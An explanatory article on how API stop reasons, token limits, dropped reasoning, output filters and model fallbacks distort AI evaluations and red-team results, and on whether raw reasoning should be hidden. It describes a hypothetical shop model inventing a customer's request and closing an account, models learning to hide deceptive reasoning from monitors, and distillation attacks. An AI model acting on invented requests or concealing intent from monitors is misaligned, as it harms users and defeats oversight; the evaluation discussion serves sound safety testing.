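| What ended the reply | Anthropic: "stop_reason" | OpenAI Chat Completions: "finish_reason" | OpenAI Responses: "status" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End token | end_turn | stop | completed |
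| Stop sequence | stop_sequence | stop | users report that it rejects stop sequences |
| Token limit | max_tokens | length | incomplete (max_output_tokens) |
| Full context window | model_context_window_exceeded | no separate value | incomplete (max_output_tokens) |

OpenAI's stop-reason values are less specific than Anthropic's. In Chat Completions, "stop" can mean either that the model finished naturally or that it reached a stop sequence. The Responses API gives the same reason for reaching a token limit and filling the context window, although a tester can usually tell them apart by comparing the output token count with the limit in the request.

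Chat Completions removes the stop string from the text it returns. Anthropic's older text-completion API did the same, and its current API records the matched string in a separate "stop_sequence" field. A tester can check how an API handles the stop string by asking the model to write it and looking at the reply.

A tool call also ends a reply, and the stop value is "tool_use" at Anthropic and "tool_calls" in Chat Completions. Claude's stop value is "pause_turn" when tools on Anthropic's servers reach their limit, ten rounds by default. The program must then send the partial reply back for Claude to finish. Safety filters have their own values, "refusal" and "content_filter".

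Anthropic's API doesn't return an error when a reply hits its length limit, so a program that checks only for errors will treat a truncated reply as complete. Anthropic advises developers to add a visible notice to truncated replies. When a reply is streamed, the stop reason arrives in a single event near the end, so a log that saves only the streamed text will omit it.

### What a stop sequence can hide

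Developers using Anthropic's older API were meant to write a conversation as a script, with a label before each speaker's lines. The API automatically stopped generation when the model wrote the label for the human's next turn. Without such a stop, a model continuing a script may write the other person's part too.

Suppose the kettle shop runs an open-weight model this way, with "Customer:" as the stop sequence. The model declines the refund, starts a new line and writes "Customer:". The server stops it there and removes the label, so the chat page shows an ordinary refusal. When a tester sends the same request without the stop sequence, the model goes on to write a message in which the customer asks to close their account, then replies that it has closed it. If the model had a tool for closing accounts, it might have closed the account even though the customer never asked it to.

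The stop sequence protects the customer here, but it also hides the fault from anyone who tests the model. The raw output would contain only the label, because generation stopped before the model wrote the invented message. The fault would appear if the shop later moved to an API that doesn't accept stop sequences.

The fault is easy to measure on Claude, because the tester can count the replies whose stop reason is "stop_sequence". If 30 out of 200 have it, the model started writing the customer's part in 15% of its replies. Chat Completions would report "stop" for all 200, so the tester would have to repeat the requests without the stop sequence and read the results.

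### Stop strings in the wrong place

A stop string can also appear where the developer didn't expect it. One of Anthropic's code examples uses "END" as a stop sequence. That would work for a short story, but SQL, a database language, uses END to close a common type of expression. If a model wrote a query containing one, the output would stop just before END, and the developer would receive broken code. A tester who didn't know about the setting might conclude that the model can't write SQL.

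If the server also checks hidden reasoning for the stop string, the developer can lose the whole answer. In the OpenAI forum thread *I’m getting “400 Unsupported parameter*, a participant gave the example of a model that reminds itself in its reasoning to write "####" at the end. The reminder contains the stop string, so the reasoning ends there and the user gets no answer.

A test in another thread, *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?*, fits this explanation. With one stop string, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, returned a server error with the message that the model had "produced invalid content". The tester then tried "@@@", which the model was unlikely to write while reasoning, and got a normal reply. This was one person's test, and the error could have had another cause.

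OpenAI's reference now states that o3 and o4-mini do not support stop sequences. The restriction seems to be wider, because a developer in *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?* reported that GPT-5.4 also rejects them. In *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?*, a user received an "unknown parameter" error from the Responses API and got it again with another participant's sample code. Developers who still need a cutoff can trim the reply in their own program. The API response then contains the full text, so an auditor can recover what the application removed.

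### When reasoning uses up the limit

Reasoning counts toward the token limit even when the developer can't see it. A sample program in OpenAI's guide allows 300 tokens for a short script and includes a message for when the model runs out of tokens during reasoning. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying its reasoning models.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, describes how a token limit can spoil a test. An evaluator copies the limit from a setup for models that don't reason. The new model reaches it while still reasoning and never writes an answer, so the scoring program records a zero. The score then reflects the limit more than the model's ability. The guide recommends checking how often the model hit the limit before trusting any score.

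Blank replies are also easy to mistake for refusals. Suppose a red-teamer sends 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 70, complies with 18 and returns 12 blank replies because it runs out of tokens. If the red-teamer counts every reply without harmful content as a refusal, the refusal rate is 82%. But the model might have complied with all 12 under a higher limit, making the refusal rate 70%.

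A model can use up even a large token limit before it answers. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven small open-weight models with a limit of 32,000 tokens for each programming task. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the replies used the whole limit on reasoning and contained no answer. Of all the replies that ran out this way, 94% contained a loop, in which the model repeated the same passage at least three times over 2,000 characters or more.

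A model stuck in a loop would probably use up a larger token limit too, so it is fair to count most of these replies as failures. However, the study always took the model's most likely next token, which can encourage repetition, so the rate may be lower under other settings. Twist and colleagues also found that switching reasoning off could be competitive for the models that ran out of tokens most often, because it guaranteed an answer. An evaluator who compared only the scores might wrongly conclude that the reasoning itself hurt performance.

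Some tasks with brief answers also used up the limit. For example, several models often ran out when they had to work out what input would make a short function return a given result.

### Counting the answers that were cut off

Suppose a model takes a 100-item test. It answers 60 items correctly and 20 incorrectly, and the token limit cuts off its answers to the other 20. Its score is 60% if the evaluator counts the cut-off answers as wrong, or 75% (60 out of 80) if the evaluator leaves those items out.

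With a higher limit, the score could be from 60% to 80%, assuming the finished answers stay the same. The 75% figure is probably too high, because it is correct only if the model would do as well on the cut-off items as on the others. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, shows that models usually write more on the questions they get wrong. The best solution is to run the 20 items again with a higher limit. If the model then answers 8 of them correctly, its score is 68%.

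Benchmarks differ in how they score cut-off answers. *ArgGYM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with a limit of 65,536 tokens, counts them as wrong because it treats finishing as part of solving a problem. Training made a model finish more often, so *ArgGYM* repeats the before-and-after comparison using only problems that both versions finished. This separates the gain from finishing more often from the gain from answering better.

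*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) excludes cut-off trials because some of its models ran on a graphics card with only 8 GB of memory, and it would be unfair to count that limit against them. But this can also remove evidence. In one condition, all 20 trials of the model phi-4-reasoning-plus were cut off, so it has no score there.

The choice can change which model ranks first. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. At the highest limit, GPT-OSS 20B led on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with about 71%. On the problems all four models finished, Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute GPT-OSS's overall lead to finishing more often, and consider both scoring methods legitimate.

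Qwen-3 32B failed to finish 59.7% of the GPQA science questions, even with 4,096 tokens. In the programming study, a model of the same family and size almost never ran out of tokens on three of the benchmarks when it had 32,000. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that the low limit caused many of the unfinished answers.

Unfinished answers can also create a misleading pattern within one model's results. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 binary addition problems of increasing size, and between 3% and 25% of its responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format. Responses ran out most often at intermediate sizes, so accuracy did not fall steadily as the problems grew. Excluding the unfinished responses would have raised accuracy at some sizes by up to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, but would not have changed GPT-5's overall grades.

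Unfinished answers should count as failures when the goal is to measure how well a product works under a fixed limit, but not when the goal is to measure dangerous abilities, because an attacker can raise the limit. In either case, evaluators should report how often each model reached the limit. In *Medmarks*, one model reached the 32,000-token limit in 13% of its evaluations, enough to affect its ranking. In *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, Gemma 4 26B left only 3 of its 2,250 responses empty, too few to matter much.

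### Reasoning dropped between turns

Text can also disappear after a reply is complete. When a user sends a new message, the software builds an input from the conversation so far and may leave out the model's earlier reasoning.

| Model | Earlier turns' reasoning, by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | kept |
| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 | removed |
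| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models | kept |
| OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 | removed |
| gpt-oss | removed once the model has given a final answer |

Suppose the customer in the kettle case next asks for a manager, and the shop's instructions now allow the exception. A model that keeps its reasoning still has its note that the kettle cost $38 and would qualify, while a model that has lost the note must work this out again from the order data and might not. The saved chat would be identical in both cases, so a reader could not tell why one model offered the refund and the other did not.

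Switching models can also remove reasoning. Anthropic suggests retrying a refused request on another Claude model, which then continues the conversation. But according to Anthropic's guide to thinking, only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read Fable 5.2's reasoning blocks. If Opus 5.5 takes over from Fable 5.2, it receives the earlier messages without the reasoning behind them, and the API returns no error.

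Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 26, 2026 change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code clear it on every later turn as well. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning for its current task. It kept working "but increasingly without memory of why", and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

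Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Its staff had trouble reproducing the problem, partly because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed thinking had suppressed it in most of their sessions. Each time the reasoning disappeared, the server could no longer reuse its stored copy of the conversation, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The token counts were therefore evidence of a problem that a transcript of messages and tool calls would not have shown.

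### Asking why, and trying again

An auditor might ask a model why it acted as it did. If the reasoning has been removed, the model can only reread the visible conversation and write a plausible explanation. Asked about the kettle, it might answer that the order was simply too old, because it gave that reason in its earlier reply. The passage in which it considered the exception is no longer in its input, so it would not be hiding the exception.

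A model that still has its earlier reasoning can consult it, but its explanation is new text and may also be wrong. The auditor can test how much the earlier reasoning matters on GPT-5.6, where developers can keep reasoning from all turns ("all_turns") or only the current one ("current_turn"). The auditor would ask the same question 20 times under each setting. If the model mentions the exception 15 times with its earlier reasoning and 4 times without it, most of the mentions probably depend on that reasoning.

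When a conversation copied from a chat page is replayed, the model may answer differently even if nothing else has changed, because the transcript lacks the reasoning, the tool results and the developer's instructions. A developer's log that includes the encrypted reasoning blocks is better, but the provider can discard those blocks even if nobody has edited the history. For example, if the model uses only the current turn's reasoning, OpenAI removes the blocks from earlier turns and gives "turn_boundary" as the reason.

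An exact copy of the input may still produce a different reply. Models choose among likely tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Under the API version that Anthropic released on October 21, 2026, any request that includes this setting fails. OpenAI has deprecated its "seed" setting, which was meant to make replies repeatable but never guaranteed it. The auditor should run each replay many times and compare how often the behavior occurs, since a single different answer is weak evidence that the original was a fluke.

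### What to log for every request

The tester should save the complete request and response, including encrypted blocks, because a field that seems unimportant now may explain a result later. These fields are the ones to check first:

| Purpose | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the reply and the model that wrote it | id, model | id, model |
| Find out why it ended | stop_reason, stop_sequence, stop_details | finish_reason, or status and incomplete_details |
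| Know the limits in force | max_tokens, stop_sequences | max_completion_tokens or max_output_tokens, stop |
| Count hidden reasoning | thinking_tokens | reasoning_tokens |
| See what reasoning the model had | thinking settings, blocks sent back | reasoning.context, input_transformations |
| Notice unexpected changes to the input | cache_read_input_tokens | cached_tokens |

Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists a thinking token count. When the API returns this count, the tester doesn't have to estimate it by subtraction.

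Each attempt needs its own record, because software can retry a request without telling the user. When the input and the requested token limit together exceed the context window, Anthropic's Claude Code normally tries again with a smaller limit, so the limit that applied may not be the one the tester set. Anthropic also gives developers sample code that asks Claude to continue a reply that hit its limit, then joins the parts. A reader would see one continuous answer, with no sign of the extra request.

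With these fields, a tester can usually explain a blank reply. If the stop reason is "max_tokens" and nearly all of the output tokens were thinking tokens, the model used up its token limit on thinking. If it is "end_turn" and the output was only two or three tokens, Claude ended its turn itself. Anthropic reports that this tends to happen after tool results, often because the developer's program added text after them. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the stop reason can also be empty. According to Anthropic's *stop reasons*, this happens when no response arrived from the API, for instance because the program replayed a stored result, so the tester has no new reply to score.

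## Output filters and what they do to red-team results

Suppose a red-teamer asks a kettle shop's AI assistant for another customer's phone number and reads, "Sorry, I can't share that." The model may have declined, or it may have written out the number and a separate output filter replaced the reply with a stock apology. The number stays private in both cases, but a model that gives out phone numbers is safe only while the filter works. If the shop moves the assistant to a host with no filter, it could start revealing customers' numbers.

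### Where filters act

Providers can check the prompt, the model's reasoning, the response as the model writes it, and the finished response. Many of these checks use a *classifier*, a program trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an earlier system with one classifier for prompts and another for responses.

A check on the request can cover more than the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. If a staff note in the order database triggered a block, the customer would see the shop refuse to answer a harmless question.

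OpenAI also checks text as the model writes it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal numerical activity for signs that harmful text is coming. If they find any, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also screens every conversation for biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics, and a specially trained reasoning model evaluates whatever that classifier flags.

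A filter can also hold back a whole reply. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company can delay a reply until further checks finish if a user may be breaking its policies. If the checks fail, no text appears.

OpenAI's summarizer blocks harmful content as it condenses the model's reasoning. Anthropic can return a "redacted_thinking" block, which contains encrypted reasoning and no readable text. A redacted block means a safety check withheld part of the reasoning, while an empty "thinking" block usually reflects only the display setting. A log viewer that keeps only "thinking" blocks will drop the redacted ones.

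### Signs in the response

The API response usually shows that a filter acted, even if the chat page shows only an apology. The signs below come from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and *Handle streaming refusals*, and from OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, help page on safety notices and guide to reasoning models.

| Sign | Provider | Likely cause | Easy to mistake for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop reason "refusal", with a category such as "cyber" | Anthropic | A classifier declined the request or stopped the reply | The model's own refusal |
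| 400 error | Anthropic | The input failed a validation or copyright check | A bug in the tester's program |
| Error code "cyber_policy" | OpenAI | The system flagged the request or suspended access | An outage |
| Status "incomplete", reason "content_filter" | OpenAI | A filter interrupted the reply | A length limit |
| "This content can't be shown" | OpenAI | An extra safety check ended in a block | The model's own refusal |
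| Text that appears and then vanishes | Anthropic | A classifier acted partway through, and the application discarded the partial reply | A lost connection |

Claude's API returns a classifier block as a successful response, even in a batch of requests, so a tester who counts only errors will miss these blocks. OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error can mean either that one request looked suspicious or that the account has temporarily lost access to the model. In the second case, later requests will fail whatever they contain, and a tester who counts them as blocked attacks will overestimate how well the filter works.

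Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about how the model's own refusals appear. The page on streaming refusals describes them as ordinary text. The billing guide for Fable 5 states that classifier blocks and model refusals both appear as "refusal", and that the category identifies the classifier. But the category can also be empty when a refusal fits none of the named policy areas. A tester should count "refusal" responses without a category separately, because it's unclear whether a classifier or the model caused them.

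A single block can also inflate the refusal count. Anthropic warns that a conversation will keep producing refusals after a block unless the developer removes or rewords the turn that triggered it. If a classifier blocks the third turn of a ten-turn conversation, the log could contain eight refusals from that one block.

Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text when a classifier stops a reply midway. An application that follows this advice removes words the user has already begun to read. Testers should keep the partial text in their logs, because it may be the only evidence of whether the model had begun to comply.

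### When another model answers

The software can pass a request to a less capable model instead of blocking it. In Claude's own applications, a blocked request to Fable 5 goes to an Opus model by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. On the API, developers have to turn this fallback on.

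Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to Fable 5 with fallback on. Fable answers 70 of them safely. Its classifiers stop the other 30, which Opus 4.8 answers instead, and three of those answers are harmful. A report that "Fable 5 gave harmful answers 3% of the time" would be wrong, because all three came from Opus. It would also count the 30 stopped requests as ones Fable answered.

The API keeps a complete record of which model answered, but the record is easy to misread. If the classifier acts partway through a streamed reply, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so two models write one answer. The event that opened the stream still names the original model. For about an hour afterwards, the API can send later turns of that conversation straight to the fallback model. These turns lack the usual marker for a switch because no model declined them. In both cases, the "usage.iterations"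 field lists every attempt and shows which model answered.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model produced each reply. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it also reports Claude's "refusal" stop reason as "content_filter", so the same event has different names in Inspect and in Anthropic's response.

ChatGPT's model switches were harder to see. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of safety routing, which could send individual messages to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only if users asked about it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted a user who complained of "silent overrides". In October, OpenAI (2025) described the router as a way to handle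 signs of acute distress with more care.

A researcher who selected GPT-4o that month to study its replies to distressed users could have been reading GPT-5's. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but this is a poor check because the router chose a model for each message. The question could go to a different model from the one that wrote the reply under study.

OpenAI's Codex had a similar gap in early 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Request logs showed which model responded, but at first only a test version of the command-line program displayed a notice. OpenAI's help page now describes an optional retry on a weaker model and says this control will not switch models without notice.

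Changing the answer without changing the model leaves even less evidence. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card disclosed a safeguard for requests about building frontier language models. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, the safeguard would limit Claude's effectiveness without triggering a fallback and would "not be visible to the user". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected within hours that users could unknowingly receive deliberately weakened answers. Anthropic apologized and reversed the policy. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason.

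Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The share could have been much higher for someone measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research, since most of their test questions might have been of the kind the safeguard targeted. The answers would still have come from Fable 5, but they would have been worse, with no error or filter code to indicate that the safeguard had been applied.

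### Separating refusals from blocks

Suppose the red-teamer makes 100 attempts to get a phone number from the kettle shop's assistant, and no number ever appears on the chat page. The shop's log shows more:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The model declined in ordinary text | 72 |
| A filter blocked the request before the model wrote anything | 8 |
| A filter stopped the reply partway through | 20 |

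Filters make mistakes, so not all 20 stopped replies are failures by the model. Someone with access to the raw text might find another customer's number in 17 of them and the shop's own number in the other three. In that case, the model gave out a private number in 17 of the 92 attempts it got to answer, or about 18%, although someone looking only at the chat page would have seen none. Nobody knows what the model would have done with the eight blocked requests, so its rate over all 100 attempts lies between 17% and 25%.

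Anthropic's billing rules are a rough guide to which blocks are most likely to be mistakes. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these are biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract reasoning. Cybersecurity is not among them, so a "cyber" block is weaker evidence that a request was harmful than a block in one of those categories.

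### What 100 clean attempts can show

Testers often have access only to the chat page. If harmful replies appear there at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so if 100 attempts produce no visible harmful replies, the 95% upper bound on the visible rate is about 3%. For *n* such attempts, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

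An output filter lowers the rate of harmful replies that red-teamers see. If the model produces harmful replies at a rate *u* and the filter catches a share *c* of them, the visible rate is *u*(1 − *c*). If the upper bound on the visible rate is 2.95%, the upper bound on *u* is therefore 2.95% divided by (1 − *c*).

| Share of harmful replies the filter catches | Underlying rate that 100 clean attempts still allow |
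|---|---|
| 0% | up to 3% |
| 50% | up to 6% |
| 90% | up to 30% |
| 95% | up to 59% |
| 98% | up to 100% |

With a filter that blocks 90% of harmful text, the same clean result is compatible with a model that produces such text almost a third of the time, and with a 98% filter, even with a model that never refuses. These are upper limits, and the true rate could still be zero. To lower the limit on the underlying rate to 3%, the tester would need about 1,000 clean attempts through a 90% filter, compared with 100 with the filter off.

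Figures in OpenAI's system card show how much a filter could conceal. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of a set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI cautions that the prompts came from programs instructed to break past models, so the older model's score does not reflect ordinary use. If both models ran behind a filter that caught 99% of harmful replies, a tester who made 100 attempts with these prompts would see nothing harmful from GPT-5.6 Sol about 39% of the time, and could easily conclude that the two models were equally safe.

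The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the filter stays the same. Red-teaming can violate both assumptions. According to OpenAI's help page, extra checks may run on every request from an account after many risky requests. Astra also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. A red-teamer's hundredth attempt may therefore face stricter safeguards than the first, so the overall rate may not apply to a new user. The tester should record the order of the attempts and any notices, and ask the provider whether the account's status changed during the test.

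The catch rate can also be misleading if the provider measured it on ordinary harmful replies. If a model complies with 10% of attacks and its filter misses 10% of harmful replies, 1% of attacks succeed if the two failures are unrelated. If the attacks that get past the model's refusals also tend to get past the filter, up to 10% could succeed. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

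### The case for both tests

Testing the complete product is the best way to measure the risk users face now, because that is what they use. It also reveals problems that a test of the model alone would miss, such as the filter blocking harmless questions. A product can be robust even if its model is not, and a test with the filter off could not show this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming with the classifiers on, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that consistently extracts detailed answers to all of the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

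A red-team result for a complete product applies only to the filters in place during the test. Anthropic updated the biology classifier for Fable 5 and 5.1 on its own services on August 6, 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow. Until then, users of the same model could have different filters depending on where they bought access. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned actions by Astra does not run on the older Chat Completions API.

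Approved customers may also get fewer restrictions, as in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for vetted cybersecurity defenders. On tasks that required a working demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. A tester with only ordinary access might conclude that the model could not write exploits.

Tests with filters off can overstate the danger to the public, who use the model with filters on. They can also understate what the model can do, because the model itself may still refuse. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment simply excludes refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the test. OpenAI therefore measures some of the most sensitive abilities on a "helpful-only" version of the model.

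If a filter records its verdicts without acting on them, a single run can show how often the model misbehaved and how much of that the filter would have caught. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, in which the safeguards ran in "observation-only mode". This design works best for single replies, because in a long task a real block would have changed everything the model did afterwards.

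### How the Astra system card labels its tests

OpenAI's card for Astra usually states which safeguards were active, although the reader has to look for this section by section.

| Test of Astra | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts | off | refused 91.5% |
| Virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | classifiers off | answered 57.8% correctly, not counting refusals |
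| SecureBio's test of harmful and harmless biology requests | on | refused 82.9% of harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones |
| Jailbreak testing by four private companies | on, with feedback on which layer blocked | no jailbreak met OpenAI's severity criteria |

The refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra alone and 82.9% for Astra with its filters are not comparable, because the prompts, the subject and the definition of a refusal all differ. They therefore don't show that Astra is safer with its safeguards off. The 82.9% rate counts both complete blocks and replies that a panel of models judged not to answer the question.

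SecureBio's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test was 66.2%. The combined count doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the filters, but other results in the card suggest the model improved. With safeguards off, Astra refused far more of the adversarial biology prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while OpenAI found that the reasoning monitor in its filters performed about as well as the one it used for GPT-5.5.

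## Whether users should see raw reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold all of a model's raw reasoning, harmless or not, whereas output filters withhold only certain passages. The practice began with o1, and OpenAI explained it in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The company wanted to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that a model was manipulating its user. It believed this required letting the model write its thoughts freely, so it decided not to train the reasoning to follow content policies or suit users' tastes. It also did not want users to see reasoning that had not been trained in this way. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision "has disadvantages".

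These reasons support different policies. A company that only worries about the public misreading the reasoning could still show it to developers, but one worried about rivals has to hide it from anyone who might train a model on it, including paying developers.

### Copying by rivals

One fear is that rivals would distill the reasoning by training their own models on it. Panfilov and colleagues explain that reasoning is better training material than answers, which give only the end of a solution. Reasoning shows how the model divided up the problem and got from one step to the next, so the student model can imitate each step.

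Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. The sample prompt asks for "complete and transparent reasoning". According to the national security site Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese laboratories, and Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries. The US government took up the complaint in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes White House adviser Michael Kratsios as warning that copying can also remove a model's guardrails, which would make distillation a safety problem as well as a commercial one. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation the core of Chinese companies'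 AI strategy, according to CyberScoop.

These accusations come from companies and a government with a stake in the matter, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the rival models gained. Still, Anthropic takes the threat seriously enough to test its defenses. It counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in coding, cyber-offense or biology, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One defense is to summarize reasoning. Another is to have Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase passages of 50 to 500 tokens that a model writes between tool calls, so an overseer who reads those passages may not be reading the model's own words either.

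The main reply to the copying argument is that a rival can reconstruct useful reasoning from what the API does return. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write out the full reasoning of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, when given only the question, the answer and a summary. They then gave this model 10,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini, with the summaries, and trained two small student models on the reasoning it wrote. The table shows the students' accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 and on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

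| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from both | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |
| R1's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Panfilov and colleagues cite Qwen's rise from 68.4% to 76.0% as evidence that even approximate reasoning helps a copier. However, the 68.4% was Qwen's score after training on answers alone, which had made it slightly worse, so the gain over the original model was 4.8 points. R1's own reasoning, which is free to use, worked almost as well for Qwen on MATH500, equally well on JEEBench, and better for Llama on both tests. By this measure, a copier with access to R1 had little reason to target GPT-5.4 mini.

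R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so the experiment doesn't show what a rival could gain from a model far ahead of every open one. Zhang and colleagues came closer to that situation by replacing R1 with a much weaker open model. Qwen then scored 73.2% on MATH500 with reconstructed reasoning, compared with 63.2% with the weak model's own reasoning. They also tested how much hiding the text hinders a copier, by treating R1 as the target and comparing its real reasoning with the weak model's reconstructions. The real text was only 0.4 points better on MATH500, but 7.4 points better on the harder JEEBench.

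Further training may close that gap. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a serious copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Distillation lets a student solve more problems at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve them reliably. The copied text therefore only has to introduce workable approaches, not match the hidden reasoning.

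In a test with an open model, Javaheri and colleagues found that a student trained on reconstructed reasoning did worse at first than one trained on the full text. After reinforcement learning, the two students performed essentially the same on the two harder mathematics tests. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers say Anthropic's own tests could overstate how much protection the summaries give, because those tests measure the student straight after distillation.

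Hiding reasoning probably makes copying a model harder without preventing it. The evidence comes from small student models and mostly from mathematics, and the results could be different for a large company trying to copy a leading agent. Javaheri and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across many related requests instead of altering every reply. This would be hard to do in real time against a copier with many accounts, but it would not require hiding anything from ordinary users.

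### Harmful details and confidential instructions

Reasoning can contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal, then tell carmakers how to prevent theft. The answer was harmless advice, while the hidden reasoning named vulnerable makes and described how thieves start the cars. This is one example, and the thefts had been widely reported, but the same thing could happen with a question about a pathogen.

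Companies could train models to avoid such topics in their reasoning, but that might make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Panfilov and colleagues, who otherwise criticize encrypted reasoning, acknowledge some benefit in letting a model consider harmful information without passing it on.

A provider can also filter harmful details out of the reasoning and show the rest, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the filter has to check far more text than if it checked only answers, and a single miss can release the harmful detail. That risk is a good reason to withhold reasoning about biological weapons, but a weak one for withholding reasoning about a spreadsheet.

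The argument that raw reasoning could reveal confidential instructions applies to even fewer people. In the kettle case, the shop would not want customers to read its rule about offering exceptions only to those who ask for a manager, though customers would benefit from reading it. But the shop's developer wrote the rule, so the model's reasoning would not reveal it to them. OpenAI accepts this for gpt-oss, where developers get the raw text. It still withholds its closed models' reasoning from developers, and the need to protect developers' instructions can't explain that.

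### Pressure to make the reasoning presentable

If a provider displays raw reasoning, a user may post a screenshot of a passage in which the model insults them or considers lying. The provider could respond by training the model not to write such passages. The next version might still consider lying but leave it out of its reasoning, and both the user and the provider's monitor would lose the warning.

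*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations. They warn that showing users a model's reasoning could create significant pressure to make it "look safe", partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to the company's reputation. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, it may also affect their ratings, and training on those ratings can then change the reasoning even though no reward depends on it directly. The researchers make no recommendation for or against showing reasoning to users, because it would also let users notice and report problems.

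Baker and colleagues found that penalizing "bad thoughts" during training can have this effect. It is less clear how much training this takes, though two accidents provide some evidence.

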